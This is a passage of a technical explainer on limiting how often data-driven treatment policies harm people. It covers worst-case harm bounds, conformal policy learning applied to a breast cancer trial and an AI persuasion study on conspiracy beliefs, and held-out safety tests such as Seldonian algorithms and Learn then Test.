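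Using "treat nobody" as the benchmark gives the harm-limited rule again, while using perfect knowledge halves the penalty. With losses measured in units of u_g, treating people who have a positive average effect could lead to a loss as large as βh̄(x) − τ(x). Leaving them untreated could lead to a loss as large as τ(x), if the treatment would harm nobody. Treating them therefore has the smaller maximum loss when τ(x) exceeds βh̄(x)/2.

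With β = 2, the harm-limited rule treats group B but not group C, and is indifferent about group A. Halving the penalty leads to treating everyone in groups A and B. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the "treat nobody" rule overly cautious in their own example, where it withholds treatment from many people whom someone with perfect knowledge would treat. In that example, they find that the perfect-knowledge benchmark comes close to the best possible decisions.

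For policies learned from data, they prove a bound on regret that holds with high probability over samples. Regret here is the amount by which the learned policy's largest possible loss exceeds the smallest such loss that any policy in the chosen class can achieve. Part of the bound comes from sampling error and shrinks like 1/√n for a class of limited complexity. The bound also includes the same two kinds of model error as Kallus's estimate of worst-case harm. If the outcome models are off by at most e and a margin condition holds with exponent m, the error from misjudging which of μ0(x) and 1 − μ1(x) is smaller shrinks like e^(1+m). The bound for the perfect-knowledge benchmark has more terms because the analyst must first estimate the policies for the other two benchmarks.

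The constants in the bound are large. With the 5,735 patients in the catheter records, 95% confidence and at least a 10% chance of each treatment for every patient, one of the sampling terms exceeds four times a constant that depends on the utilities. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how fast the error shrinks than for estimating its size. It also limits the loss of utility, not the share of people harmed. More data does not remove all of this loss. In the simulations, regret relative to perfect knowledge levels off above zero when harms and benefits have different weights, because the coupling remains unknown.

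Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to the catheter records, using small decision trees based on ten clinical variables. The effect-based rule gave the procedure to 75% of patients. A tree that weighs harms and benefits equally harms at most 6% of patients, but it may withhold the procedure from more than 18% who would be saved by it. Treating almost nobody could deny up to 25% of patients a procedure that would save them, and treating almost everybody could harm up to 30%. The equal-weight tree has lower estimated mortality than either extreme.

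Another version of the rule uses only two facts about each patient: the estimated chance of surviving two months and whether there is a do-not-resuscitate order. With equal weights, the rule gives the procedure to patients without such an order whose estimated chance of survival is below 50%. As the weight on harm rises, this threshold falls until no patient qualifies.

### Changing a policy that is already in use

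Many decision makers already have a policy and want to improve it. Scauda and colleagues therefore measure harm against each person's current treatment and group people by covariates and current treatment. With one treatment, a group's priority is the average gain from switching divided by the worst-case harm of switching. Jin and Egami independently derived the same ranking for the special case where nobody has the treatment yet.

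Stopping a treatment also counts towards the harm limit. Suppose 70% of a group would do well without a drug and 50% do well with it, and all of them now take it. Stopping the drug would raise the average outcome by 0.2, but it could harm up to 30% of the group, since some of them may do well only on the drug. With a priority of only 0.67 (0.2/0.3), this group might have to stay on a drug that is worse for it on average. A harm limit thus favours the policy already in place, even if nobody would choose it today.

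Scauda and colleagues show that, with several treatments and yes/no outcomes, the best policy either leaves people on their current treatment or moves them straight to the one with the highest average outcome in their covariate group, skipping any intermediate ones. They call this "leapfrogging". The groups move in an order of priority that does not depend on how many people currently have each treatment.

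The new treatment with the highest success rate in the group is at least as good as any other new treatment on both gain and worst-case harm. If a share μ of the group do well on their current treatment and a share μ′ would do well on a new one, the gain is μ′ − μ and the worst-case harm is the smaller of μ and 1 − μ′. A higher μ′ therefore raises the gain and never raises the worst-case harm.

One example has three treatments, numbered 0 to 2. Treatment 1 is best for the first covariate group, and treatment 2 is best for the second.

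| Covariate group | Current treatment | Good outcome now | Good outcome on best treatment | Gain | Worst-case harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 20% | 65% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 55% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

Everyone in the second group comes before anyone in the first, although the first group would gain more. People in the second group on treatment 0 skip treatment 1. Ruling out negative correlations moves people in the first group on treatment 0 ahead of people in the second group on treatment 1. An assumption about the coupling can therefore affect who comes first as well as how many people the limit allows.

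For outcomes that vary by degree, Scauda and colleagues limit the harm value, which is the average size of losses. Leapfrogging then also requires the best treatment to give people at least as high a chance of exceeding any given score as every other treatment does. In their example, where this condition fails, everyone starts on a treatment that gives 30% of people a score of 2 and the rest 0. A second treatment gives everyone a score of 1. A third has the highest average, 1.2, because it gives 60% of people a score of 2 and the rest 0. Moving everyone to the second treatment raises the average from 0.6 to 1, with a worst-case loss of 0.3. Moving two thirds of people to the third treatment gives the same average but a worst-case loss of 0.4, so the second treatment can be the better choice.

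The priority order does not depend on the unknown coupling if outcomes are jointly normal with the same spread under every treatment and the analyst assumes the same minimum correlation for all groups. The order then follows the average gain divided by the standard deviation, and the assumed correlation affects only how far down the list treatment can go before reaching the limit.

### The breast cancer trial

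Scauda and colleagues illustrate the method with I-SPY2, a trial that compares several drugs given before breast cancer surgery with a shared control treatment. They use data on 987 patients in ten treatment arms and four tumour subtypes, defined by the presence of hormone receptors (HR) and the protein HER2. A good outcome is a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains at surgery. For each subtype, they ask which treatments should be replaced first by the one with the highest response rate.

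If the true response rates matched the estimates from the trial, the worst-case ranking of the 24 possible switches would have a correlation of 0.61 with the ranking by average gain, where 1 means the same order. Assuming the two outcomes are never negatively correlated raises this to 0.83. But many of the groups are small, and in simulations with the trial's actual group sizes, each method finds only about half of its own true top three or top six switches.

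To allow for this uncertainty, Scauda and colleagues sort the groups into tiers, placing one group above another only if the probability that its priority is higher exceeds 70%. By average gain, the top tier contains only control patients with triple-negative tumours, which have neither hormone receptors nor HER2. Ruling out negative correlations gives the same top tier. By worst-case priority, the top tier contains three control groups. The paper prints one name twice, but the response rates suggest that the other two are the HER2-positive groups with and without hormone receptors. The raw response rates explain why the top tier differs between average gain and worst-case priority.

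| Control patients | Response on control | Response on best arm | Gain | Worst-case priority | Priority without negative correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-negative | 19% | 66% | 47 points | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| HR-positive, HER2-positive | 16% | 51% | 36 points | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| HR-negative, HER2-positive | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The triple-negative group stands out by average gain, and even more once negative correlations are excluded. In the worst case, the three groups are close together. Scauda and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such tiers, after clinical review, to decide which treatments to discontinue for a subtype, but they present the analysis only as an illustration. The trial adjusted its randomisation as results came in and used finer biomarker groups than these four, so the raw response rates may differ from those that patients of each subtype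 would have under each treatment.

The limit applies to the population as a whole, so most of the harm could fall on one subgroup. A decision maker could add separate limits for subgroups, but a single ranking would then generally no longer solve the problem.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

The main objection to these rules is that they withhold useful treatment because of harm that probably will not happen. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a group rarely reaches its worst case, and a policy's harm rate reaches the bound only if every group it treats does so at once. Few doctors would expect this, although it is consistent with the data.

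The three-group example illustrates how much benefit can be lost under the worst-case rule. If outcomes are independent within each group, the harm rates are 8% in A, 3.75% in B and 15% in C. The worst-case rule would then harm 2.6% of the population, about half of what the limit permits. An analyst who was sure that the correlation was not negative could treat all of A and B and about a fifth of C. This would raise the gain from 0.133 to 0.214, which means about 81 more good outcomes per 1,000 people.

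However, the milder assumption rests on judgement rather than trial data. If the worst case held, the less cautious policy would harm 10.5% of people, twice the limit. A decision maker with outside knowledge of the coupling can use the same ranking with a lower bound on harm, as Wu and colleagues recommend. Without that knowledge, a policy is certain to stay within the limit only if it allows for the worst case.

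This reply is convincing only to someone who already wants a fixed limit on harm. The constraint counts people whom the treatment harms, but not those who do badly because they did not get it. Halving the penalty, as in the perfect-knowledge benchmark, takes both kinds of error into account. In the three-group example, it raises the gain from 0.133 to 0.200, but worst-case harm rises to 8.3%, so the decision maker has to give up the 5% limit.

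## Harm limits that hold without a correct outcome model

The learned rules described so far stay within a harm limit only if their estimates of μ0(x) and μ1(x) are accurate. Jin and Egami's method, conformal policy learning, uses fitted models only to rank people for treatment, and sets the cutoff by counting outcomes in calibration data. If the data come from a randomised trial, the harm rate stays at or below α for any sample size and any coupling, however poor the models are.

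A harm limit alone is easy to meet. Treating a random 5% of people cannot harm more than 5% of the population, but it gives up nearly all of the benefit. A useful method has to guarantee the limit while treating many more people.

### Exchangeability and conformal p-values

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution, as with independent draws from one population. If a clinic measures the blood pressure of 19 patients and then of one more from the same population, the new patient is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that the new patient has the lowest reading is therefore 1 in 20, whatever the distribution of blood pressure.

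A conformal p-value turns this fact into a test. The analyst gives every case a score and computes

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score no higher than the new case) / (1 + number of calibration cases).

If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, then P(p ≤ α) ≤ α for every α. With 19 calibration cases, p is 5% only when the new case has the lowest of the 20 scores, and ties can only make p larger. The scores may come from any model fitted to other data. A bad model produces uninformative scores, but they are still exchangeable, so the bound holds.

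Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, adapted the idea to choosing cases whose unknown outcomes are likely to be good, such as promising compounds in drug discovery. Their hypotheses are unusual because each concerns a random outcome instead of a fixed parameter. Jin and Egami do the same for treatment decisions. For each new person they test the hypothesis that treatment would harm this person, meaning that Y(1) = 0 and Y(0) = 1. A small p-value is evidence against harm, so the rule treats when p ≤ α. They need a p-value for which

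P(treatment would harm the new person and p ≤ α) ≤ α.

The left-hand side is the harm rate, because a person is harmed only if treatment would harm them and they receive it. An ordinary p-value gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes rejection rare among the cases where the hypothesis is true. Here, someone whom treatment would harm may have a much higher chance than α of receiving it, as long as such people are rare enough.

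Jin and Candès could observe the outcome of every calibration case, but trial records don't show whether treatment harmed a given person, which makes calibration difficult.

### The algorithm

In the simplest version, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment in the trial.

1. Split the trial data at random. Fit models of μ0(x) and μ1(x) to one part and keep the other for calibration.
2. In the calibration part, flag everyone whom treatment might harm. These are the treated people with a bad outcome and the untreated people with a good one.
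3. For each set of covariates x, use the models to predict which arm of the trial has the smaller share of flagged people. Keep the people in that arm and drop those in the other.
4. Give each person a priority, the estimated effect divided by the estimated worst-case harm rate. This is the ranking from the previous section.
5. For a new person, compute p = (1 + number of flagged people kept whose priority is at least as high) / (1 + number of people kept).
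6. Treat the new person if p ≤ α and the estimated effect is positive.

Jin and Egami call the flag a proxy label. It equals Y for treated people and 1 − Y for untreated people, and a value of 0 marks someone whom treatment might harm. Everyone whom treatment would harm is flagged, because such a person does badly with treatment and well without it, and either result gives a 0. A flag does not prove harm, though, since a treated patient who died might have died anyway.

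Jin and Egami call the third step selective calibration. Among people with covariates x, the share with a flag is 1 − μ1(x) in the treated arm and μ0(x) in the untreated arm. The worst-case harm rate h̄(x) is the smaller of these two shares, so keeping only the arm with the smaller share at each x makes the flag rate equal h̄(x).

Suppose the calibration data contain 40 treated and 40 untreated people from each of the three equal groups in the previous section, and their outcomes match the group rates exactly.

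| Group | Priority | Flagged among 40 treated | Flagged among 40 untreated | Arm kept | p-value for a new member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 2 | 30 | treated | 3/121 = 2.5% |
| A | 2 | 16 | 8 | untreated | 11/121 = 9.1% |
| C | 0.67 | 20 | 12 | untreated | 23/121 = 19.0% |

The algorithm keeps 120 people. For a new member of group A, it counts the ten flagged people with a priority of at least 2, two in B and eight in A. Adding one to both the count and the total gives 11/121, or 9.1%. With a harm limit of 10%, the rule treats new members of A and B but not C.

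The p-value is close to the worst-case harm rate of a policy that treats everyone with the same or higher priority, which is 1.7% for B alone, 8.3% for A and B, and 18.3% for all three groups. The extra one in the count makes the rule slightly more cautious and sets a minimum size for the calibration set. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of people kept, so at a limit of 2.5% the rule treats nobody unless n is at least 39.

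The same example shows what selective calibration gains. If the analyst kept both arms and the same ranking, the 32 flags in group B alone would give a p-value of 33/241, or 13.7%, and nobody would get the treatment. Keeping only the treated arm would give p-values of 2.5% for B and 15.7% for A, so only B would get the treatment. All of these versions respect the harm limit.

### Why the limit holds

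The proof starts from a hypothetical p-value, p*, that only an analyst who knew exactly whom treatment would harm could compute. The analyst ranks the new person together with the N people kept for calibration. Those whom treatment would harm come first, in order of priority, and everyone else comes after them. Then p* is the new person's rank divided by N + 1.

If the new person is exchangeable with the people kept, they are equally likely to have any rank among them, so P(p* ≤ α) ≤ α. Selecting an arm preserves exchangeability because the algorithm keeps exactly one arm for each set of covariates, and a coin toss assigned people to arms. Everyone in the calibration data therefore had a 50% chance of being kept, whatever their covariates and potential outcomes, so the people kept have the same distribution as the population.

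Now suppose that treatment would harm the new person. In that case p* counts the people kept whom treatment would also harm and whose priority is at least as high. The real p-value counts the flagged people with at least that priority. Since everyone whom treatment would harm has a flag, the second count is at least as large as the first, and p ≥ p*. It follows that

P(harm and p ≤ α) ≤ P(harm and p* ≤ α) ≤ P(p* ≤ α) ≤ α,

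where "harm" means that treatment would harm the new person. The probability covers the trial data as well as the new person, so the guarantee is marginal.

Bad models can reduce the policy's benefit, but they do not break the harm limit as long as they come from data that the analyst did not also use for calibration. In the example, suppose the models rank the groups backwards, with C first. The 12 flags in C give a p-value of 13/121, or 10.7%, so at a limit of 10% nobody gets the treatment. If the models instead kept the untreated arm of group B, its 30 flags would push every p-value above 25%.

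Getting the most benefit does require good models. Jin and Egami prove that the average outcome approaches that of the best policy under a limit on worst-case harm if the estimates of μ0(x) and μ1(x) converge to the true values. The theorem assumes that no sizeable group of people shares exactly the same priority, because the rule does not divide such a group at random.

Some trials treat more than half of their participants, or different shares of different groups. The people kept then no longer resemble the population, so the analyst has to weight them. If a trial treats 60% of people, those kept from the treated arm had a 60% chance of being kept and get a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67. Those kept from the untreated arm get 1/0.4, or 2.5. To compute the p-value, the analyst then adds up weights instead of counting people, and uses the new person's own weight in place of the extra 1. The harm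 limit still holds at any sample size, as long as the analyst knows the treatment probabilities.

### When the treatment probabilities are unknown

In observational records the probabilities, and so the weights, are themselves estimates. Jin and Egami obtain them in two stages, which they call "learn-then-balance". The analyst first fits a propensity model and computes preliminary weights from it. The final weights are then the most even ones, with the smallest sum of squares, that make the people kept match the full set of records on the averages of two quantities:

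- the estimated worst-case harm rate, counted as zero for people whom the policy would leave untreated;
- the preliminary weight itself.

The match has to hold within a tolerance that shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

The result is a form of double robustness, meaning that as the number of records grows, the harm rate ends up at or below α if either the propensity model or the outcome models converge to the truth. If the propensity model is right, matching on the preliminary weight keeps the final weights close to the correct ones. If only the outcome models are right, the weights may be wrong for many people, but the first match ensures that the weighted harm at the cutoff agrees with the harm in the population. Without the balancing step, accurate outcome models would not be enough for this argument.

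The excess of the policy's harm rate over α shrinks with the product of the two models' errors. If each error shrinks like n^(−1/4), the excess is of order 1/√n. With 10,000 records, errors of around 0.1 in each model would correspond to an excess of around 0.01. The theorem does not specify the constant, so it gives the rate at which the excess shrinks but not its size in a given study. Unlike the usual bounds for policies chosen from a class of candidates, this bound does not get worse as the class becomes more complex.

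The theorem also assumes that there is overlap, that harm changes steadily around the cutoff, and that people do not bunch there. It does not correct for unmeasured confounding, which biases the outcome estimates and makes the weights wrong even when the recorded propensity is modeled perfectly.

| Claim | Trial with known probabilities | Observational records |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate at most α | Any sample size, any models | Large samples, if the propensity model or the outcome models are accurate |
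| Best average outcome under the worst-case limit | Large samples, if the outcome models are accurate | Large samples, if the outcome models are accurate |

### Simulations

Jin and Egami first simulate balanced trials with a harm limit of 10% and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 people, each with 20 covariates. The covariates affect outcomes roughly linearly in two of the four settings and nonlinearly in the other two. In one setting of each kind, the analyst cannot see some of the covariates. Every setting uses the most harmful coupling that fits the outcome rates. They then apply each learned policy to 1,000 new people and average the results over 200 runs.

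Conformal policy learning uses three quarters of each trial to fit the models and the rest for calibration. Its average harm rate stays close to the 10% limit in all four settings, whether the outcome model is logistic regression or a random forest. All three competing methods far exceed the limit. Conformal policy learning's average outcome is also fairly close to what it would be with perfect models, even where logistic regression is the wrong kind of model.

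| Method | Whom it treats | Why it broke the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tree | Those picked by the small decision tree with the best estimated average outcome | It has no harm limit |
| Threshold | Those with the lowest estimated worst-case harm, until the estimates add up to the limit | The estimates were inaccurate |
| Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) | Those picked by the small decision tree with the best estimated average outcome within a harm limit | It assumes that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated, and here they were |

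The threshold method uses the same outcome models as conformal policy learning, so the comparison isolates the effect of calibration. The threshold method adds up the same estimates it used to select people, so it cannot detect when they are too low. Conformal policy learning counts outcomes in separate data, so if the models underestimate harm, there are more flags than they predicted.

The third method failed because Li, Zheng and colleagues bound harm with the harm rate under independence, μ0(x)(1 − μ1(x)), instead of the worst-case rate h̄(x). They use this product because it is smaller and easier to optimise.

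This choice makes a large difference in the first setting. Under that setting's formulas, the average person has about a 73% chance of a good outcome with treatment and 32% without. The product bound is about 0.32 × 0.27, or just under 9%, so a rule based on it could treat everybody and appear to meet the 10% limit. But under the coupling in the simulation, treating everybody harms about 26% of people.

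Jin and Egami argue that every coupling produces the same data, so each method would make the same decisions under any of them. This is their answer to the possible objection that they tested the method under conditions it was never meant for. An analyst could not have told from the trial that the assumption was false.

The same fact means that conformal policy learning can leave people untreated unnecessarily. If the two outcomes were independent in the first setting, treating everybody would harm fewer than 9% of people, which is within a 10% limit. The method would still treat only about four people in ten. Its harm rate would be far below the limit, and most of those left out would have had a positive average effect. The simulations show the method at its most efficient, because they use the one coupling of the outcomes under which its harm rate reaches the limit.

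Another experiment varies the share of people for whom the treated arm has fewer flags than the untreated arm. Calibrating with treated people alone works well when that share is high and poorly when it is low, and the reverse is true of calibrating with untreated people alone. Selective calibration often does about as well as the better of the two, which is useful because analysts rarely know in advance which arm will be more informative.

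Jin and Egami also test a version that aims to treat as many people as possible. It ranks people by estimated worst-case harm alone, lowest first. In most of their simulations it makes nearly the same decisions as the version that maximises the average outcome, and they suggest that researchers can use either. One of their own experiments gives a reason for caution. It has a harm limit of 1% and three groups:

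- Half of the population has a large average effect, 30 percentage points, and a worst-case harm rate of 35%.
- A quarter nearly always does well, with or without treatment, and gains slightly from it.
- A quarter nearly always does badly, and treatment lowers its chance of a good outcome by one or two points.

The version that maximises the average outcome uses most of its harm allowance on the first group, although a 1% limit lets it treat only about 3% of the population there. The other version treats far more people, across the two small-effect groups. Many of them belong to the group that treatment makes slightly worse off on average, because this version does not check that the effect is positive.

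Jin and Egami repeat the four settings for observational records, with treatment probabilities that depend on the covariates. The harm rate stays below 10% whether the algorithm knows the true weights or estimates them. They test double robustness separately, with a 5% limit. Harm stays within that limit when only the propensity model or only the outcome models are deliberately wrong, and also when random forests estimate both. When both are wrong, the algorithm can moderately exceed the limit. Jin and Egami designed this setting to make the algorithm fail, and they note that in many other settings the caution built into the flags would make up for the wrong weights.

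### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

The empirical study uses a trial that Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) report in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated how strongly they believed it. Some then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was prompted to argue them out of the theory using evidence tailored to their reasons. The others talked to the model about a neutral topic. Among 2,190 believers, the persuasive conversation reduced belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

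A conversation that reduces belief on average can still leave some people more convinced than they would otherwise have been. Jin and Egami therefore ask who should have the conversation if it is allowed to harm at most 2.5% of people. They count a belief score below 50 as a good outcome, so the conversation harms a person who would score below 50 after neutral small talk but 50 or above after the persuasive conversation.

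They include all of the roughly 3,300 people in the raw data, and use 40% for fitting models, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing. The models use demographic and political characteristics, attitudes to AI, the initial strength of belief, and a numerical summary of the text in which people described their theory. In the test set of 667 people, 27.4% of those who had the persuasive conversation ended up below 50, compared with 10% of the others.

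| Policy | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated good outcomes | Estimated worst-case harm (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 667 | 27.4% | 3.9% (1.1) |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Treat a random 2.5% | 16 | 10.4% | 0.1% (0.02) |
| Conformal, best average outcome | 605 | 25.4% | 2.5% (0.9) |
| Conformal, most people treated | 615 | 25.0% | 2.1% (0.9) |

The version that maximises the average outcome withholds the conversation from 62 people, or 9% of the test set. It gains about 15 points, compared with 17 for treating everybody. Most of the people it treats began with a firm belief. Hardly any of them would drop below 50 after a neutral conversation, so the persuasive conversation could harm few of them, and its average effect on them is large. Familiarity with AI and trust in it make little difference to the decisions.

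The test set is too small to confirm the harm figures. The estimate for the first conformal policy is 2.47%, just under the 2.5% limit, with a standard error of 0.94 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 4.3%. The interval for treating everybody, about 1.7% to 6.1%, also includes the limit, so the test set does not establish Jin and Egami's claim that this policy violates it. That estimate is also of worst-case harm, and the true rate may be well below it. Unlike treating everybody, the conformal policies have a proof that covers them whatever the test set shows.

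The proof applies only if the models use only information about people from before treatment. In their appendix, Jin and Egami mention "dialogue-length variables" among the inputs, although the list of covariates there contains none. If these variables measure the length of the conversations in the experiment, nobody could know them when deciding whom to treat, and the treatment could have changed them. Costello and colleagues have posted a correction archive for the trial's data, and Jin and Egami do not specify which version they analysed.

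### Where the guarantee stops

The method needs yes/no outcomes because a single graded outcome rarely rules out harm. A treated patient who scores 7 out of 10 might have scored 8 without treatment, so the same kind of flag would mark almost everyone. Converting scores to yes/no, as in the conspiracy study, hides some losses and exaggerates others. A person whose belief rises from 60 to 95 because of the conversation does not count as harmed, but one who ends up at 50 instead of 49 does.

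It also covers only a single choice between treatment and no treatment. In a sequence of decisions, each action changes the states people reach later. The people who face the second decision under the new policy would differ from those in the calibration data, so the exchangeability argument would no longer apply.

New people must come from the same population as the trial. If they differ only in their covariates, for example because they are older, Jin and Egami multiply each weight by how much more common those covariates are among the new people than in the trial. The guarantee is exact if the analyst knows this ratio and approximate if the analyst has to estimate it. To set a separate limit for a subgroup, they calibrate only on its members, so each subgroup needs enough calibration data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) contains a more general result for ordinary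 conformal p-values. If a rule selects which new cases to consider, the p-value remains valid among them when the analyst compares each one only with calibration cases that the same rule selects.

Weighting cannot correct for a change in the treatment itself. The calibration outcomes in the conspiracy study come from conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, so a programme that used a different model or different instructions would need a new trial before it could claim the same limit.

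## Testing measured harm before a policy is released

The methods so far all have to account for an outcome that nobody sees. A decision maker can avoid this problem by defining harm as an event that someone can record, such as a serious bleed or a dangerously low blood sugar reading, and testing how often a policy leads to it before releasing the policy. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) presents a general framework built around such tests.

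The user chooses a failure probability δ and a measure g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably. With a harm limit α, for instance, g could be the policy's rate of recorded harm minus α. If a(D) is the policy that an algorithm a learns from the data set D, the algorithm must satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is a high-confidence guarantee like the one described earlier, but it limits recorded harm instead of the harm rate. At δ = 5%, the algorithm would return a policy over the limit for at most one data set in twenty. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

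A Seldonian algorithm may also return no policy, a result called "No Solution Found". This counts as safe in the framework because the decision maker can usually keep the current policy. An algorithm that never returned a policy would satisfy the condition, so designers also have to make this result rare. Keeping the current policy does not help if that policy is over the limit, and Thomas and colleagues accept that the framework may not suit decisions where there is no existing policy to fall back on.

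A limit is also easier to choose than a harm penalty. In a simulated hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues wanted the average prediction errors for two groups of applicants to differ by less than 0.1, where aptitude scores mostly ranged from −3 to 3. Meeting this limit on average with a penalty required a weight of about 4.9. They found that weight by drawing 1,000 training sets from a distribution that a real user would not know.

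### The held-out safety test

Most Seldonian algorithms follow the same steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts. One of Thomas and colleagues' algorithms uses 20% for learning and 80% for testing.
2. Use the first part to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Measure the candidate's harm on the second part.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound, which is at least as high as the candidate's true harm rate with probability 1 − δ or more.
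5. Release the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return no solution.

An unsafe release happens only if a candidate's true harm rate is above the limit but the upper bound on that rate is not. The bound is then below the true rate, which happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of an unsafe release is also at most δ.

This argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate, so a bad model leads to refusals or poor performance but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. To reduce refusals, the algorithm searches for the best-performing candidate among those it predicts will pass. The first part of the data may make a candidate look safer than it is, so one version doubles the margin of error when it predicts the test result.

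Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, a gap of about 0.3 grade points according to UMass Amherst's general-audience summary, *AI Safety*. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05. In a second experiment with the same records, other fairness algorithms often broke the limits when they had little data. The Seldonian ones broke them less than 5% of the time under all five definitions of fairness, but with little data they often returned no solution or lost accuracy.

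### How many cases a test needs

If a policy harms a share p of people, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 299, that chance is just under 5%. A test that finds no harm in 299 cases therefore supports a harm rate below 1% at 95% confidence.

This is the simplest case of an exact binomial bound. In general, the upper bound is the harm rate at which the test would have had probability δ of finding no more harms than it did. The more harms the test finds, the more cases it needs to support the same claim.

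| Harms found | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, which also covers losses that vary by degree between 0 and 1. It adds a margin of

√(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

to the average loss in the test. At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.01 takes about 15,000 cases. With no harm in 299 cases, the Hoeffding bound is 7.1%, compared with 1% for the exact bound. With six harms in 1,200 cases, it is 4.0%, while the exact bound is still just below 1%.

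The difference is large because Hoeffding's margin allows for outcomes that vary as much as possible, as when half of all cases end in harm. Rare events vary much less, and the exact bound accounts for this. For graded losses, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) combines two tighter inequalities. Its method also needs 299 cases if every loss in the test is zero.

Many Seldonian algorithms use Student's t-test, which estimates the spread of outcomes from the data and usually needs fewer cases. The test assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call these algorithms quasi-Seldonian. The approximation is poor when harm is rare. For example, if a test finds no harm in ten cases, the estimated spread and the upper bound on harm are both zero.

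Small tests also reject good policies. With 299 cases and a limit of 1%, a policy with a true harm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing, because a single harm means failure. With 4,000 cases, the test can allow 29 harms, and the same policy passes about 98% of the time.

### Testing more than one candidate

Suppose an analyst skips the split, tests 20 candidates on the same 299 cases and releases one that shows no harm. If every candidate has a harm rate just over 1%, each has about a 5% chance of passing. If their results are also independent, at least one passes about 64% of the time, and the analyst then releases a policy that breaks the 1% limit while claiming 95% confidence that it does not.

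In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) explain that choosing the most ambitious policy that still looks safe creates a selection bias, because it favours estimates of harm that are too low. A learning algorithm may compare thousands of policies on its training data, so that data cannot also serve as a test. The same problem arises when a team adjusts a policy that failed a test and retests it on the same held-out data.

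Learn then Test corrects for the number of candidate policies tested. The analyst lists the candidates without using the test data, then tests the hypothesis that each one's harm rate exceeds α. For yes/no harm, the p-value is the probability of finding no more harms than were observed if the true rate were exactly α. The method approves candidates with small p-values, using a cutoff that keeps the chance of approving any unsafe candidate at or below δ.

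The simplest cutoff comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each has to pass at 0.25%, which takes 597 harmless cases instead of 299. With 1,000 candidates it takes 986, so the number of cases needed grows slowly as the list gets longer.

If the analyst can guess which candidates are safest, fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. A hospital might first test a policy that treats the 10% of patients with the highest priority, then one that treats 20%, and so on. Each test uses the full δ, and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve an unsafe policy only if it approves the first unsafe one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. The analyst must fix the order before seeing the test data.

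The analyst may then release any approved policy, including one chosen because it performs best on the same data. If no candidate passes, the method returns no policy. It can also enforce several limits at once, for example on deaths and on serious bleeding, by using the largest of a candidate's p-values.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited how often an image classifier could reject familiar images as unfamiliar and how often its list of possible labels could miss the right one. They set δ, the allowed probability of breaking these limits, to 10%, and the procedure broke them in 10% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A user should therefore treat δ as a failure rate that may occur, even though cautious bounds often keep failures well below it.

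### Testing a policy that nobody has used

A developer can run a new language model on held-out prompts, but a hospital may not want to try a new treatment policy on patients just to find out whether it is safe. It can estimate the harm from records of the old policy by importance weighting. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the old policy chooses action a for someone with covariates x, and π(a | x) the probability under the new one. The analyst multiplies each recorded loss by

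w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)

and averages the results. Actions that the new policy would choose more often thus count for more. The method needs overlap, and the analyst has to know the old probabilities.

Suppose the old policy gives a high dose to a random 10% of patients and the new one would give it to half. Records of high doses then get a weight of 5, and the rest get 0.56. A single harm can add 5 to the total instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin is five times as wide. A margin of 0.01 then requires 25 times as many records, or about 375,000.

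Over a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy always takes the same action in a given state. After ten steps, only one record in 1,024 matches the new policy's choices, and that record has a weight of 1,024. A Hoeffding margin of 0.01 would then require about 16 billion records.

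Exact bounds help, but they still require too many records. In this example, the matching records are a random sample of what would happen under the new policy, so 299 of them without harm would support a harm rate below 1%. Finding 299 matches would take about 306,000 records, and each further step would double the number of records needed.

Thomas and colleagues avoid the product by changing what the algorithm learns. In their simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes, a policy determines the dose before each meal. The system draws a policy for each day from a probability distribution, and the algorithm learns a better distribution. Each day then has a single weight, the new probability of drawing that day's policy divided by the old probability. The algorithm compares only a few candidate distributions and divides δ among the tests.

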